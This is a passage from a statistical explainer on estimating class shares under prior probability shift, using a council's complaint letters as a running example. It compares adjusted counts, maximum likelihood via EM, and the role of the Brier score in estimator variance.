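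The probabilistic adjusted count, which Bella and co-authors proposed in 2010, uses mean predictions instead of counts. In the training data, the mean prediction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 for complaints and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 for other letters. The new mean of 0.25 lies between them, and its position gives the share:

q = (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.4

Neither correction needs a calibrated classifier. With the exaggerated outputs of 0.9 and 0.02, the class means are 0.548 and 0.108, the mean on the new data is 0.284, and the estimate is again (0.284 − 0.108)/0.44 = 0.4.

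### The denominator is the Brier skill score

For a calibrated classifier, the gap of 0.25 between the class means is also the Brier skill score on the training data. To see why, write E for the average over all training letters. Among letters with prediction h, a fraction h are complaints and 1 − h are not, so

mean prediction for complaints = E[h²] / p

mean prediction for other letters = E[h(1 − h)] / (1 − p) = (p − E[h²]) / (1 − p)

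Subtracting the second from the first gives

gap = (E[h²] − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = variance of h / (p(1 − p))

This is the resolution divided by the uncertainty, which is the skill score of a calibrated classifier.

The correction can therefore take a second form:

q = p + (mean prediction − p) / skill = 0.2 + 0.05/0.25 = 0.4

This version is known as DeBias. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (Tasche, 2024) shows that it is identical to the probabilistic adjusted count if the data are unlimited, though the two can differ in finite samples. DeBias does need calibration. With the exaggerated outputs, whose variance is too large, it gives an estimate of 0.31.

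Dividing by the skill score magnifies noise. If chance raises the mean prediction from 0.25 to 0.26, the estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.44. With a weaker classifier whose skill is 0.05, the same 0.01 increase would raise the estimate by 0.20. A weaker classifier's predictions vary less from letter to letter, but this offsets only part of the difference.

The classifier must be calibrated for the gap to indicate how much the noise affects the estimate. The exaggerated outputs have a larger gap, 0.44, but their noise is larger by the same factor, so the estimate is no steadier.

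### Maximum likelihood

Both corrections reduce all the predictions to one number. The maximum-likelihood estimator uses the whole distribution of predictions and picks the share under which the observed letters are most probable. In the example, a letter gets a prediction of 0.6 with probability 0.1 + 0.5q and a prediction of 0.1 with probability 0.9 − 0.5q. The logarithm of the likelihood is therefore

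300 ln(0.1 + 0.5q) + 700 ln(0.9 − 0.5q)

| Candidate share q | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −639.0 |
| 0.3 | −617.3 |
| 0.4 | −610.9 |
| 0.5 | −616.5 |

The maximum is at 0.4. Most classifiers give nearly every letter a different prediction, but the method still works without a model of the text. By Bayes' rule, a letter's features are h/p times as common among complaints as in the training data overall, and (1 − h)/(1 − p) times as common among other letters. Each letter therefore multiplies the likelihood by

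q × h/p + (1 − q) × (1 − h)/(1 − p)

and by a factor that doesn't depend on q. The classifier's output is all that is needed.

Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general method for problems with missing data. Here the missing data are the labels. The algorithm fills them in with probabilities, re-estimates the share from those probabilities, and repeats:

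1. Start with the training share p as the estimate of q.
2. Adjust every prediction to the current estimate. Multiply h by q/p and 1 − h by (1 − q)/(1 − p), then divide the first product by the sum of the two.
3. Take the average of the adjusted predictions as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

| Round | Share at the start | 0.6 becomes | 0.1 becomes | New estimate |
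|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.129 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.711 | 0.154 | 0.321 |
| 10 | 0.389 | 0.793 | 0.221 | 0.392 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.229 | 0.400 |

The first round gives 0.25, the plain average of the predictions. That average implies that the predictions were too low, so the second round raises them, which raises the average again. The algorithm stops when the average of the adjusted predictions matches the share used to adjust them. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their simulations, where the classifier separated the classes better than this one does.

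The adjusted predictions of 0.80 and 0.23 are the true shares of complaints in the two groups, so the council can also use them to decide about individual letters. The algorithm was originally meant for such decisions, and the estimated share was a by-product. On a set of diabetes data, the adjustment raised the share of correctly classified patients from 67.4% to 76.3%.

With two classes, a computer can skip the rounds and solve for q directly. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, gives the equation. Let R be the ratio of how common a letter's features are among complaints to how common they are among other letters, which is 6 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.44 for a prediction of 0.1. The estimate is the q at which the average of

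(R − 1) / (1 + q(R − 1))

over the test letters is zero. A solution between 0 and 1 exists only if the averages of R and of 1/R are both above 1, and it is then unique. Otherwise the likelihood is highest at 0 or 1. In the example this happens when at most 10% or at least 60% of the letters are flagged, the same cases in which the adjusted count reaches or passes the ends of the range.

Unlike the two adjusted counts, maximum likelihood depends on calibrated predictions. The exaggerated outputs of 0.9 and 0.02 would give an estimate of 0.31 instead of 0.40. The council should therefore first recalibrate the classifier on held-out training letters.

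The likelihood can also be used to test whether the share has changed. Twice the difference between the log-likelihoods at 0.4 and 0.2 is 56. If the share had not changed, a value above 6.6 would occur only one time in a hundred. With 100 letters in the same proportions, the value would be 5.6, which is not quite significant at that level. Saerens and colleagues recommend adjusting the predictions only after a significant result, because an unnecessary adjustment slightly lowered accuracy in their simulations.

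### Why the estimates differ in practice

An estimator is Fisher consistent if it gives the true share when applied to the whole population instead of a sample. Under prior probability shift, the adjusted count, the probabilistic adjusted count and maximum likelihood are Fisher consistent, but plain counting and averaging are not.

The consistent methods usually give different estimates on a finite sample. This doesn't show up in the running example because its classifier has only two outputs, which leaves one number to use, the share of letters in the upper group. Suppose the classifier also recognises letters that mention a landlord, so it has three outputs.

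| Prediction | Share of complaints | Share of other letters | Expected among 100 new letters | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30 | 33 |
| 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.165 | 23.5 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.735 | 46.5 | 47 |

The observed counts differ from the expected ones by chance. The adjusted count estimates the share of positives as 0.46 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.39 with a threshold of 0.2. The probabilistic adjusted count gives 0.42, and maximum likelihood gives 0.41.

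The threshold of 0.2 is the share of positives in the training data, and it maximizes the difference between the true and false positive rates, at 0.675 instead of 0.5. The statistician Jerome Friedman proposed this choice. With plenty of letters, all thresholds should give about the same share, so large differences between their estimates suggest that the shift is not a prior probability shift.

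### What the comparisons found

Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on 500 artificial items of each class and tested them on sets of 1,000 items.

| True share | Maximum likelihood | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Maximum likelihood and the adjusted count both left some bias towards the training share of 50%, and the adjusted count left more. Part of the reason may be that the classifier's error rates were measured on its own training set, where a network usually performs better than on new data. This would overestimate the gap between the true and false positive rates and make the correction too small. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, maximum likelihood was closer on two (24.8% against 31.3% for diabetes, 18.0% against 26.2% for breast cancer),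 and the adjusted count was closer on liver disorders.

Castaño and colleagues avoided this problem by using cross-validation, which scores each training item with a classifier that was not trained on it. In their simulations, the probabilistic adjusted count had a smaller average error than the adjusted count for every combination of sample sizes. With 50 training items per class and 50 test items, the error was 6.2 percentage points for the probabilistic adjusted count and 7.2 for the adjusted count. With 2,000 of each, the errors were 1.1 and 1.3 points, although the classifier still misclassified about 16% of items.

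They recommend methods that keep more of the distribution of predictions. One such method sorts the predictions into eight bins and chooses the share of positives for which the mixture of the two training histograms best matches the test histogram. The adjusted count is the same method with two bins.

Igiraneza and colleagues combine bins with the likelihood. They use labelled data to estimate how often each class falls into each bin, so the predictions don't have to be calibrated. Their method gave the narrowest reliable intervals when the classifier was strong and the labelled set was more than half as large as the test set. Maximum likelihood with the EM algorithm gave the second-narrowest intervals, and often had a smaller average error on real data.

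Researchers still disagree about the best method. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the EM algorithm with recalibrated predictions as the best earlier approach and reports that its own method outperforms it on two image datasets. Tasche notes that Friedman's method seems to outperform the EM algorithm on many real datasets, and suggests that it may be less sensitive to errors in the probabilities because it only has to put each item on the right side of one threshold.

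### More than two classes

If the council sorts letters into ten departments, the adjusted count becomes a system of ten equations, one for each department's share of the classifier's decisions. The EM algorithm changes only in step 2, which covers ten probabilities instead of two. The council shouldn't estimate each department's share separately by treating all other letters as one negative class. When the departments' shares change, the mix of departments within that class changes, and so does the distribution of its features.

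## Why does a lower Brier score reduce the variance of the estimated share?

When the share of complaints changes, the adjusted counts and maximum likelihood still estimate it correctly on average in large samples, but any single estimate is off by chance. A classifier with a lower Brier score makes these chance errors smaller. Tasche derived the exact relation for the maximum-likelihood estimator in 2021. It implies that estimating the share from n unread letters is as precise as reading n × skill of them, where skill is the classifier's skill score.

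### The case for a less accurate classifier

Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, pointed out that even a mediocre classifier gives an accurate count if its false positives cancel out its false negatives. In a 2008 paper quoted by Tasche, he added that a better classifier may cost a lot to develop, with no guarantee of success, and that good estimation methods work with a much less accurate one. Esuli, Sebastiani and Abbasi objected in 2010 to a popular accuracy measure because it worsens with the total number of errors, while the error in a count depends only on the difference between false positives and false negatives. Barranquero, Díez and del Coz argued in 2015, by contrast, that a method for estimating shares must also classify well to be trusted.

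In the running example, the errors cancel on average when 20% of the letters are complaints. The count then has a standard error of 1.3 points for 1,000 letters, the same as if a clerk had read them all. When 40% are complaints, the count is ten points too low, about seven times its standard error. The council cannot tell whether the errors cancel unless it already knows the share.

Forman thought the two kinds of error were unlikely to balance, and he called it ill-conceived to tune the threshold in training until they do, because the balance depends on the share in the new data. His case for using imperfect classifiers therefore requires correcting the count. He compared plain counting with the adjusted count and with a mixture model, which finds the mix of the two classes' training scores that best matches the new scores. On 21 text-classification tasks, with true shares from 5% to 95%,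 the mixture model was off by about 6 percentage points on average with 10 positive training documents, and by about 2 with 50 or 200.

These average errors combine bias and variance, so they don't show how much a better classifier would have helped. Forman's other experiments gave mixed evidence on whether a better classifier improves the estimates. The mixture model did worse when he replaced his main classifier, a support vector machine, with the usually weaker naive Bayes method. It also did worse when he selected the most useful features for the support vector machine, a step that had improved classification in earlier work.

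Correcting the count increases the standard error. In the running example, the correction doubles every change in the flagged share, including the random ones, so the standard error rises from 1.3 to 2.5 points. To find out whether another estimator could avoid this increase, we need to know how precise any estimator could be.

### Fisher information and the Cramér-Rao bound

Let f₁(x) be how common the features x are among complaints, and f₀(x) how common they are among other letters. Tasche assumes prior probability shift, so both stay the same in the new data, and enough training data to know both exactly. If the share of complaints is q, the features x occur among the new letters with frequency

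f(x) = q f₁(x) + (1 − q) f₀(x)

A letter helps to estimate q if this frequency depends strongly on q. The measure is the slope of its logarithm:

slope(x) = d ln f(x) / dq = (f₁(x) − f₀(x)) / f(x)

Statisticians call this slope the score, which is unrelated to the Brier score. A positive slope means the letter is evidence for a higher share, and a negative slope means it is evidence for a lower one. Letters whose features are equally common in both classes have a slope of zero and don't help estimate the share. The slopes average zero at the true share, and the average of their squares there is the Fisher information, I.

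| Prediction | Frequency among complaints | Frequency among other letters | Frequency among all letters, q = 0.2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5/0.8 = −0.625 |

Here I = 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.5625.

According to the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate from n letters can have a variance below 1/(nI). To prove this, let W be an unbiased estimate and S the sum of the slopes of the n letters, which has variance nI. The covariance of W and S equals the rate at which the expected value of W changes with q. This rate is 1 because the expected value of an unbiased estimate is q. The square of a covariance is at most the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ variance of W × nI.

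With 1,000 letters, the lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimate is 1/1,562.5 = 0.00064, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The corrected count reaches this bound, so no unbiased estimate based only on this classifier's two outputs can have a lower variance. Plain counting has a lower variance because it is biased. Its expected value changes by only 0.5 points when the true share changes by 1 point, which reduces its bound to a quarter of the unbiased one, or 0.00016.

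For more complicated classifiers, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimator approaches the bound as the number of letters grows. Its asymptotic variance, the large-sample variance multiplied by n, is 1/I.

### From Fisher information to the Brier score

Let η be the probability that a new letter with features x is a complaint. By Bayes' theorem, η = q f₁(x)/f(x), and therefore 1 − η = (1 − q) f₀(x)/f(x). Substituting both into the slope gives

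slope = η/q − (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (η − q) / (q(1 − q))

A letter's evidence about the share is thus proportional to how far its probability lies from the average. Since the average of η over the new letters is q, the average squared slope is

I = variance of η / (q²(1 − q)²)

The variance of η is the resolution, and the Brier score of η is the uncertainty minus the resolution, q(1 − q) − variance of η. The asymptotic variance of the maximum-likelihood estimator is therefore

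q²(1 − q)² / variance of η = q²(1 − q)² / (q(1 − q) − Brier score)

This is Tasche's result. Dividing the top and bottom by q(1 − q) turns it into

asymptotic variance = q(1 − q) / skill score

In the running example, with the share still at 20%, this is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which agrees with 1/1.5625.

If a clerk reads m letters drawn at random, the variance of the observed share is q(1 − q)/m. An estimate from n unread letters has variance q(1 − q)/(n × skill). The two are equal when m = n × skill, so the 1,000 scored letters give the same variance as 250 letters read by a clerk. The standard error of the estimate is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if a clerk had read all 1,000.

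The formula also shows that Forman's view holds when there are many letters. With a million letters, the classifier's standard error is 0.08 points and a perfect classifier's is 0.04, so the reduction in variance from a better classifier would hardly matter. With 100 letters for each district and month, the standard errors are 8 points and 4 points, and the difference could determine whether the council notices a doubling of complaints.

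Forman compared his methods with hand-counting and calculated that a person has to read about 100 items to estimate a share of 40% to within ten percentage points, and 1,500 to estimate a share of 4% to within one. For the same precision, the council's classifier would need 350 unread letters in the first case and about 16,500 in the second, because its skill score is 0.29 when 40% of letters are complaints but only 0.09 when 4% are.

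### Which Brier score counts

The Brier score in the formula is the score that the true probabilities η, given the features the classifier uses, would get on the new letters. Nobody can measure it directly without labels for those letters, and it can differ in two ways from the score a council would find in a test report.

Because η is calibrated by definition, only the refinement error affects the variance of the estimated share. Recalibrating the exaggerated outputs of 0.9 and 0.02 lowers their Brier score but can't add information about the share.

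Better features can. If the classifier also recognises letters that mention a landlord, its Brier score falls from 0.12 to 0.105 and its skill rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The 1,000 letters are then worth 346 read ones instead of 250, which is the same gain as collecting 38% more letters. Tasche gives the general version of this argument. Discarding part of the features can only raise the Brier score of η, and so can only raise the variance. (The inequality for the variances in Tasche's paper is the wrong way round, though the reasoning that leads to it is correct.)

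Second, a low Brier score may only reflect a rare class. If 2% of letters are complaints, the base-rate forecast scores 0.0196, but nobody could estimate the share from it, however many letters they had. The running classifier, once recalibrated for this population, scores 0.0186. With 1,000 letters, the standard error of its estimated share is 2.0 points, as large as the share itself. That is not much below the 2.5 points at a share of 20%, even though the Brier score is six times lower.

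Brier scores are therefore comparable for this purpose only within one population. Within a population, q(1 − q) is fixed and the rest of the formula depends only on the Brier score, so a lower Brier score of η always means a lower variance.

### What a better classifier gains

Tasche illustrates the result with a single numerical feature that follows a normal distribution in each class, with equal spread and different means. The further apart the means, the better the feature separates the classes. The new data contain 100 items, 20% of them positive. His formula converts the standard errors he calculated into Brier scores.

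| AUC | Implied Brier score | Standard error, maximum likelihood | Standard error, sample mean matching | Equivalent number of labelled items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.154 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 4 |
| 0.76 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 15 |
| 0.86 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 32 |
| 0.92 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 49 |
| 0.98 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.052 | 77 |
| 0.998 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 92 |

Lowering the Brier score reduces the standard error most when the classifier is weak. The standard error halves between the first two rows, where the Brier score falls by 0.019, but hardly changes between the last two, where the score falls by 0.024. The variance is inversely proportional to the resolution, which is close to zero for a weak classifier, so a small absolute increase in resolution is a large relative one. For example, lowering the Brier score from 0.155 to 0.14 raises the resolution from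 0.005 to 0.02, which halves the standard error. Lowering it from 0.02 to 0.005 raises the resolution from 0.14 to 0.155, which reduces the standard error by only 5%.

No classifier can bring the standard error below 0.040, the value for 100 labelled items. The reason is that q is the share in the population from which the items come, and 100 items are a random sample of it even if someone has read them all. The council may care only about the share among the letters it has actually received. In that case, the error that remains has a variance of approximately

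(q(1 − q)/n) × (Brier score / resolution)

and a perfect classifier has no error. For the 1,000 letters in the running example, the standard error falls from 2.5 to 2.2 points. The Brier score matters even more here, since it appears in the numerator as well as through the resolution.

The formulas hold for large samples, and they fail in one row of Tasche's table. With an AUC of 0.503, the standard error is 10, although the estimate always lies between 0 and 1. This result means only that 100 items contain practically no information about the share. Even the standard error of 0.200 in the first row is a doubtful measure of the estimate's actual spread, since a normal distribution with that standard error would put one estimate in six below zero.

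### Other estimators

The maximum-likelihood estimator has the lowest possible asymptotic variance, but many analysts prefer simpler methods. Most of these average some function g of each letter's features and compare the result with the average of g in each class:

q = (mean of g − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ is the average for complaints and m₀ the average for other letters. For the adjusted count, g is 1 for flagged letters and 0 for the rest. For the probabilistic adjusted count, g is the classifier's prediction. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern called such methods ratio estimators in 2019.

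The asymptotic variance of a ratio estimator is the variance of g divided by (m₁ − m₀)². The gap m₁ − m₀ equals the covariance of g with the label divided by q(1 − q), and g has the same covariance with η as with the label. Substituting this gives

asymptotic variance = maximum-likelihood variance / (correlation of g and η)²

The variance of every ratio estimator is thus the variance implied by the Brier score of η, multiplied by a factor that depends on the correlation between g and η. A correlation of 0.9 raises the variance by 23%. The factor is 1 only if g is a linear function of η. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) proves the corresponding result for the slopes: the functions that minimise the asymptotic variance are exactly those linear in the slopes. It also extends this result to more than two classes.

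The classifier for landlord letters has three outputs, 0.6, 0.34 and 0.02, which makes the differences easy to see. The table gives the asymptotic variances after training at a share of 20%.

| True share | Maximum likelihood | Probabilistic adjusted count, DeBias | Friedman's method (threshold 0.2) | Adjusted count (threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
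| 80% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Without a shift, the predictions are the true probabilities, so the probabilistic adjusted count and DeBias are as good as maximum likelihood. As the share moves away from 20%, the predictions become less closely correlated with η, and these two methods do worse than maximum likelihood. Friedman's method uses only a yes or no for each letter, but it does better than both when the share reaches 80%. A threshold of 0.5 does badly at every share because it treats the landlord letters, a third of which are complaints in the training data, the same as letters that are almost never complaints.

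Tasche found the same pattern in his 2024 comparison, which used normally distributed features and a training share of 15%. Neither DeBias nor Friedman's method was better across the whole range of true shares. DeBias was almost optimal near 15%, but much worse than Friedman's method when the true share was above 80%. The variance of Friedman's method doesn't depend on the training share, so it is the safer simple choice if the council expects large changes.

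Sample mean matching, the other estimator in the table of standard errors, uses the raw numerical feature as g. In Tasche's setting, with a distance d between the class means and a spread of 1 within each class, its variance is exactly

(1/n) × (1/d² + q(1 − q))

The first term is the extra variance due to overlap between the classes, which shrinks as the feature improves, and the second is the variance for labelled items. For the same precision, the method needs about 4% more items than maximum likelihood at an AUC of 0.64, and about 26% more at 0.92. Tasche also found that this disadvantage is larger when one class is much more common than the other. A better feature still reduces the variance of both estimators, and in every row of the table the choice of feature matters far more than the choice of estimator.

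However, a better classifier doesn't guarantee a lower variance for every ratio estimator. If an analyst keeps a badly chosen threshold, better probabilities may reduce the variance only a little, because the correlation between g and η can fall while the Brier score improves.

### Simulated confidence intervals

Before he derived the formula, Tasche tested the effect of accuracy by simulation in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019). He again used a normally distributed feature in two versions, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.76. For each setting he generated 100 test samples, estimated the share with ten methods and calculated 90% confidence intervals. The most favourable setting had 500 test items, 20% of them positive, and unlimited training data split equally between the two classes.

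| Method | Interval length, AUC 0.96 | Interval length, AUC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 7.4 points | 15.1 points |
| Matching histograms with 8 bins | 7.4 points | 15.5 points |
| Probabilistic adjusted count | 7.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Adjusted count (threshold 0.5) | 8.5 points | 19.1 points |

An interval from 500 labelled items would be 5.9 points long. The weaker feature doubles the length for every method, so an analyst who has only that feature would need about four times as many items. Changing the method makes much less difference, and part of the adjusted count's disadvantage arises because Tasche calculated its intervals slightly conservatively.

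Tasche calculated the maximum-likelihood intervals from the Fisher information, so their lengths don't test the formula independently. How often they contain the true share does test it, and they contained it in 91 of 100 samples with the better feature and 94 with the weaker one. The estimates were off by 1.7 and 3.2 points on average, where the formula implies 1.8 and 3.6. With 100 samples, differences of this size can be due to chance.

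In small samples, a weaker feature can cause bias as well as variance. In the journal version, *Confidence Intervals for Class Prevalences under Prior Probability Shift*, one test used a true share of 5%, 100 training items and 50 test items. The maximum-likelihood intervals were 14 points long for the better feature and 33 points for the weaker one, and the estimates averaged 5.6% and 8.4%. The weaker feature's estimates vary widely but cannot be below zero, so those that would have been negative become zero, while the overestimates remain and raise the average. With that feature, 38% of the estimates were exactly 0 or 1. This weakens the case for combining a poor classifier with a correction, since the correction removes the bias only if the sample is large enough.

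Tasche also checked whether estimating the share among the 50 sampled items, instead of the share in the population, requires a separate kind of interval. For nearly all methods, the ordinary confidence intervals contained the sample's actual share often enough. This is expected because an estimate tends to be closer to the share in its own sample than to the share in the population.

The formula also leaves out the uncertainty from limited training data. Tasche repeated the estimate for 500 test items using the better feature, but with only 100 training items, 33 of them positive. Intervals calculated from the Fisher information were still about 7 points long, but only 75 in 100 contained the true share. He then used bootstrapping, which recalculates the estimate many times on random resamples of both the training and the test data. The bootstrap intervals were 12 points long, and 92 in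 100 contained the true share.

The longer intervals imply that the limited training data accounted for roughly three fifths of the variance. Scoring more unread letters reduces only the remaining two fifths. A council with a million letters and 100 labels would therefore gain more from labelling a few hundred more letters, which would also help it train a classifier with a lower Brier score.

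## Does a lower Brier score on the training data guarantee a better estimate on the test data?

No. The variance of the estimated share depends on the Brier score in the new population. The council can't measure that score without labels, so it can only rank classifiers on labelled letters from the training population. That ranking holds for the new letters under certain conditions, but it can reverse if those conditions aren't met.

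The classifier must also not have seen the labelled letters in training. In *Brier Curves*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) fitted two decision trees to half of a set of credit records. On that half, the more complex tree scored 0.042 and the simpler one 0.068. On the other half, both scored 0.126, so the complex tree's advantage came entirely from memorising the training records. The training scores below are therefore scores on held-out letters from the training population.

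### When the ranking carries over

Tasche gives three conditions in his paper on quantifier variance. The simplest is that one classifier's features are a function of the other's, as when one classifier ignores whether a letter mentions a landlord and the other doesn't. Let η be the true probability given all the features and η′ the true probability given the reduced ones. Then η′ is the average of η over all letters that look alike after the reduction. Averaging within groups can't increase a variance, so η′ varies at most as much as η. The variance of the estimated share is inversely proportional to the variance of the probabilities, so

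asymptotic variance with reduced features ≥ asymptotic variance with all features

This is inequality 6.4 in Tasche's paper, which prints it in the wrong direction. The argument holds for any share of complaints, so the richer features do better in both populations.

Most comparisons are between features of which neither is a function of the other. For these, Tasche's second condition uses the ROC curve. At a threshold c, the expected loss per new letter is

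(1 − c) × q × (1 − true positive rate) + c × (1 − q) × false positive rate

A classifier with the true probabilities always uses the point on its ROC curve where this loss is smallest. If its curve is never below another classifier's, its true positive rate is at least as high at every false positive rate, so its loss is no higher at any threshold. Its Brier score is the average of these losses, so it is no higher either. The ROC curve doesn't depend on the share of complaints, so the council can check this condition once, on the training data, for every share that might come up later.

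For the normally distributed features in Tasche's table of standard errors, moving the class means apart raises the whole ROC curve, so the AUC alone is enough to rank them correctly.

### Brier curves

The third condition uses a plot that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues named the Brier curve. It shows the average loss at each threshold when the council flags every letter with a prediction above that threshold:

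B(c) = (1 − c) × share of letters that are missed complaints + c × share of letters that are false alarms

By the threshold representation, the Brier score is twice the area under this curve. (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues double the height, so that the area is exactly the Brier score.)

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, shows how the curve of the true probabilities changes with the share of complaints. If the share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that any letter is a complaint rise by a factor of 16, because the odds for the whole population go from 1:4 to 4:1. A threshold of 0.5 on the new probabilities therefore flags exactly the same letters as a threshold of 1/17, or 0.059, on the old ones. In general, let s be the old threshold that corresponds to the new threshold c. Since both flag the same letters, the true and false positive rates are the same, and

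new B(c) = old B(s) × (1 − c)q / ((1 − s)p)

The multiplier depends only on thresholds and shares, so it is the same for every classifier. If one classifier's curve is nowhere above another's in the training population, the same is true in the test population, so the area under the first classifier's curve is no larger there. For true probabilities, this condition is equivalent to ROC dominance, because Tasche gives formulas that convert this curve into the ROC curve and back.

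### Two features that swap places

When the curves cross, the ranking can reverse. Suppose that feature A is a phrase that appears in half of all complaints and in no other letters. Feature B is a keyword that appears in every complaint and in half of the other letters. Complaints made up 20% of the letters in the council's training data, and their share has since risen to 80%.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
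|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.5 | 1 |
| False positive rate | 0 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score at 20% | 0.089 | 0.133 |
| Brier score at 80% | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| Standard error at 20%, 1,000 letters | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Standard error at 80%, 1,000 letters | 3.1 points | 1.9 points |

The entry for feature A at 20% can be checked by hand. A tenth of all letters contain the phrase, and all of those are complaints. Of the other nine tenths, one in nine is a complaint, so the Brier score is 0.9 × 1/9 × 8/9 = 0.089.

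Feature A has the lower Brier score on the training data, but it is the wrong choice for the new letters. The council would need about 2,700 letters with feature A to get the precision that 1,000 letters give with feature B. The AUC is the same for both features, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

Feature A identifies half of the complaints with certainty, which is most useful when complaints are rare. Feature B does the same for half of the other letters, which is most useful when those are rare. The Brier curves in the training population cross at a threshold of 0.2:

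| Threshold | Loss with feature A | Loss with feature B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Feature B is better at only a fifth of the thresholds, so it has a worse Brier score on the training data. The shift moves the crossing point from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes feature B better at four fifths of the thresholds.

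The asymptotic variance is q(2 − q) for feature A and 1 − q² for feature B, where q is the new share of complaints, so feature A is the better choice whenever that share is below 50%. The training score favors the wrong feature only if the share moves from one side of 50% to the other. Balanced training data cause a more common problem. If researchers collect equal numbers of complaints and other letters, both features have a Brier score of 0.167 and look equally good. But in a population with 2% complaints, the standard errors for 1,000 letters are 0.6 percentage points for feature A and 3.2 for feature B.

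### What to check instead

The council can't measure the test Brier score, but under prior probability shift it can calculate what the score would be at any share it considers plausible. It needs only the held-out training letters and calibrated predictions:

1. Adjust each prediction to the candidate share q, as in the EM algorithm.
2. Compute the Brier score of the adjusted predictions, giving each complaint the weight q/p and every other letter the weight (1 − q)/(1 − p).
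3. Put the result into the variance formula.

For feature A at a candidate share of 80%, each complaint gets a weight of 4 and each other letter a weight of 0.25. The prediction for letters without the phrase rises from 0.11 to 0.67. With 1,000 held-out letters, the weighted squared errors add up to 133, so the Brier score is 0.133. The council can repeat this for several shares and choose the classifier that does best over the whole range, or the one whose worst standard error is smallest. If it has few labelled complaints, the result will be noisy because each one counts four times as much as usual.

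Once the council has an estimate of the share, it can check the resolution on the new letters by using the variance of their adjusted predictions as an estimate. In the earlier example with a share of 40%, the adjusted predictions are 0.80 for 300 letters and 0.23 for 700. Their variance is 0.069, which gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points.

When two features' curves cross, using both features is often best. A letter with the phrase is certainly a complaint, and a letter without the keyword certainly isn't. The remaining half of the letters contain the keyword but not the phrase. Of these, 20% are complaints when the overall share of complaints is 20%, and 80% are when it is 80%. At both shares, the Brier score is 0.08 and the standard error for 1,000 letters is 1.8 points. Each single feature is a function of the pair, so the pair can't do worse than either feature alone at any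 share. Tasche's *Calibrating sufficiently* also gives a formula for combining two finished classifiers at the threshold where their curves cross. Here the formula uses feature B's predictions below 0.2 and feature A's above 0.2, and its outputs of 0, 0.2 and 1 equal the true probabilities.

These guarantees apply to true probabilities. But a classifier fitted to 100 labelled letters can do worse on the test data when engineers add features, because it has more ways to fit noise.

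### Miscalibrated predictions

Miscalibrated predictions bias the maximum-likelihood estimate, as the exaggerated outputs of 0.9 and 0.02 did, and collecting more letters won't correct the bias. Suppose half of the training letters were complaints, and a network flags 80% of complaints and 20% of other letters. A flagged training letter then has a 0.8 probability of being a complaint, but the network is overconfident and outputs 0.95 for flagged letters and 0.05 for the rest. If 80% of the new letters are complaints, the network flags 68% of all the new letters. The estimate q is calculated as if the network flagged 95% of complaints and 5% of other letters, so 0.05 + 0.9q = 0.68 and q is 70%. With 1,000 letters, this bias of ten points is six times the standard error.

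Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, worked out the error for a classifier of this type. Restated for the share, with a the true probability for flagged letters and c the stated one, its size is

|1 − 2q| × |a − c| / |2c − 1|

The error grows with the miscalibration and with the distance between the new share and the training share of one half. A miscalibrated classifier can therefore look reliable as long as the share doesn't change. In the example, the adjusted count, which doesn't need calibrated predictions, gives the correct share: (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.8.

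Garg and colleagues also proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to the true share if the predictions are calibrated and distinguish the classes at all, even if they are far from the true probabilities given all the features. With more than two classes, the whole set of probabilities has to be calibrated jointly, because calibrating each class separately is not enough. They interpret the adjusted count as roughly maximum likelihood with a very coarse recalibration, which loses the information in the finer predictions. In their experiments, maximum likelihood had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the adjusted count, depending on the size of the shift.

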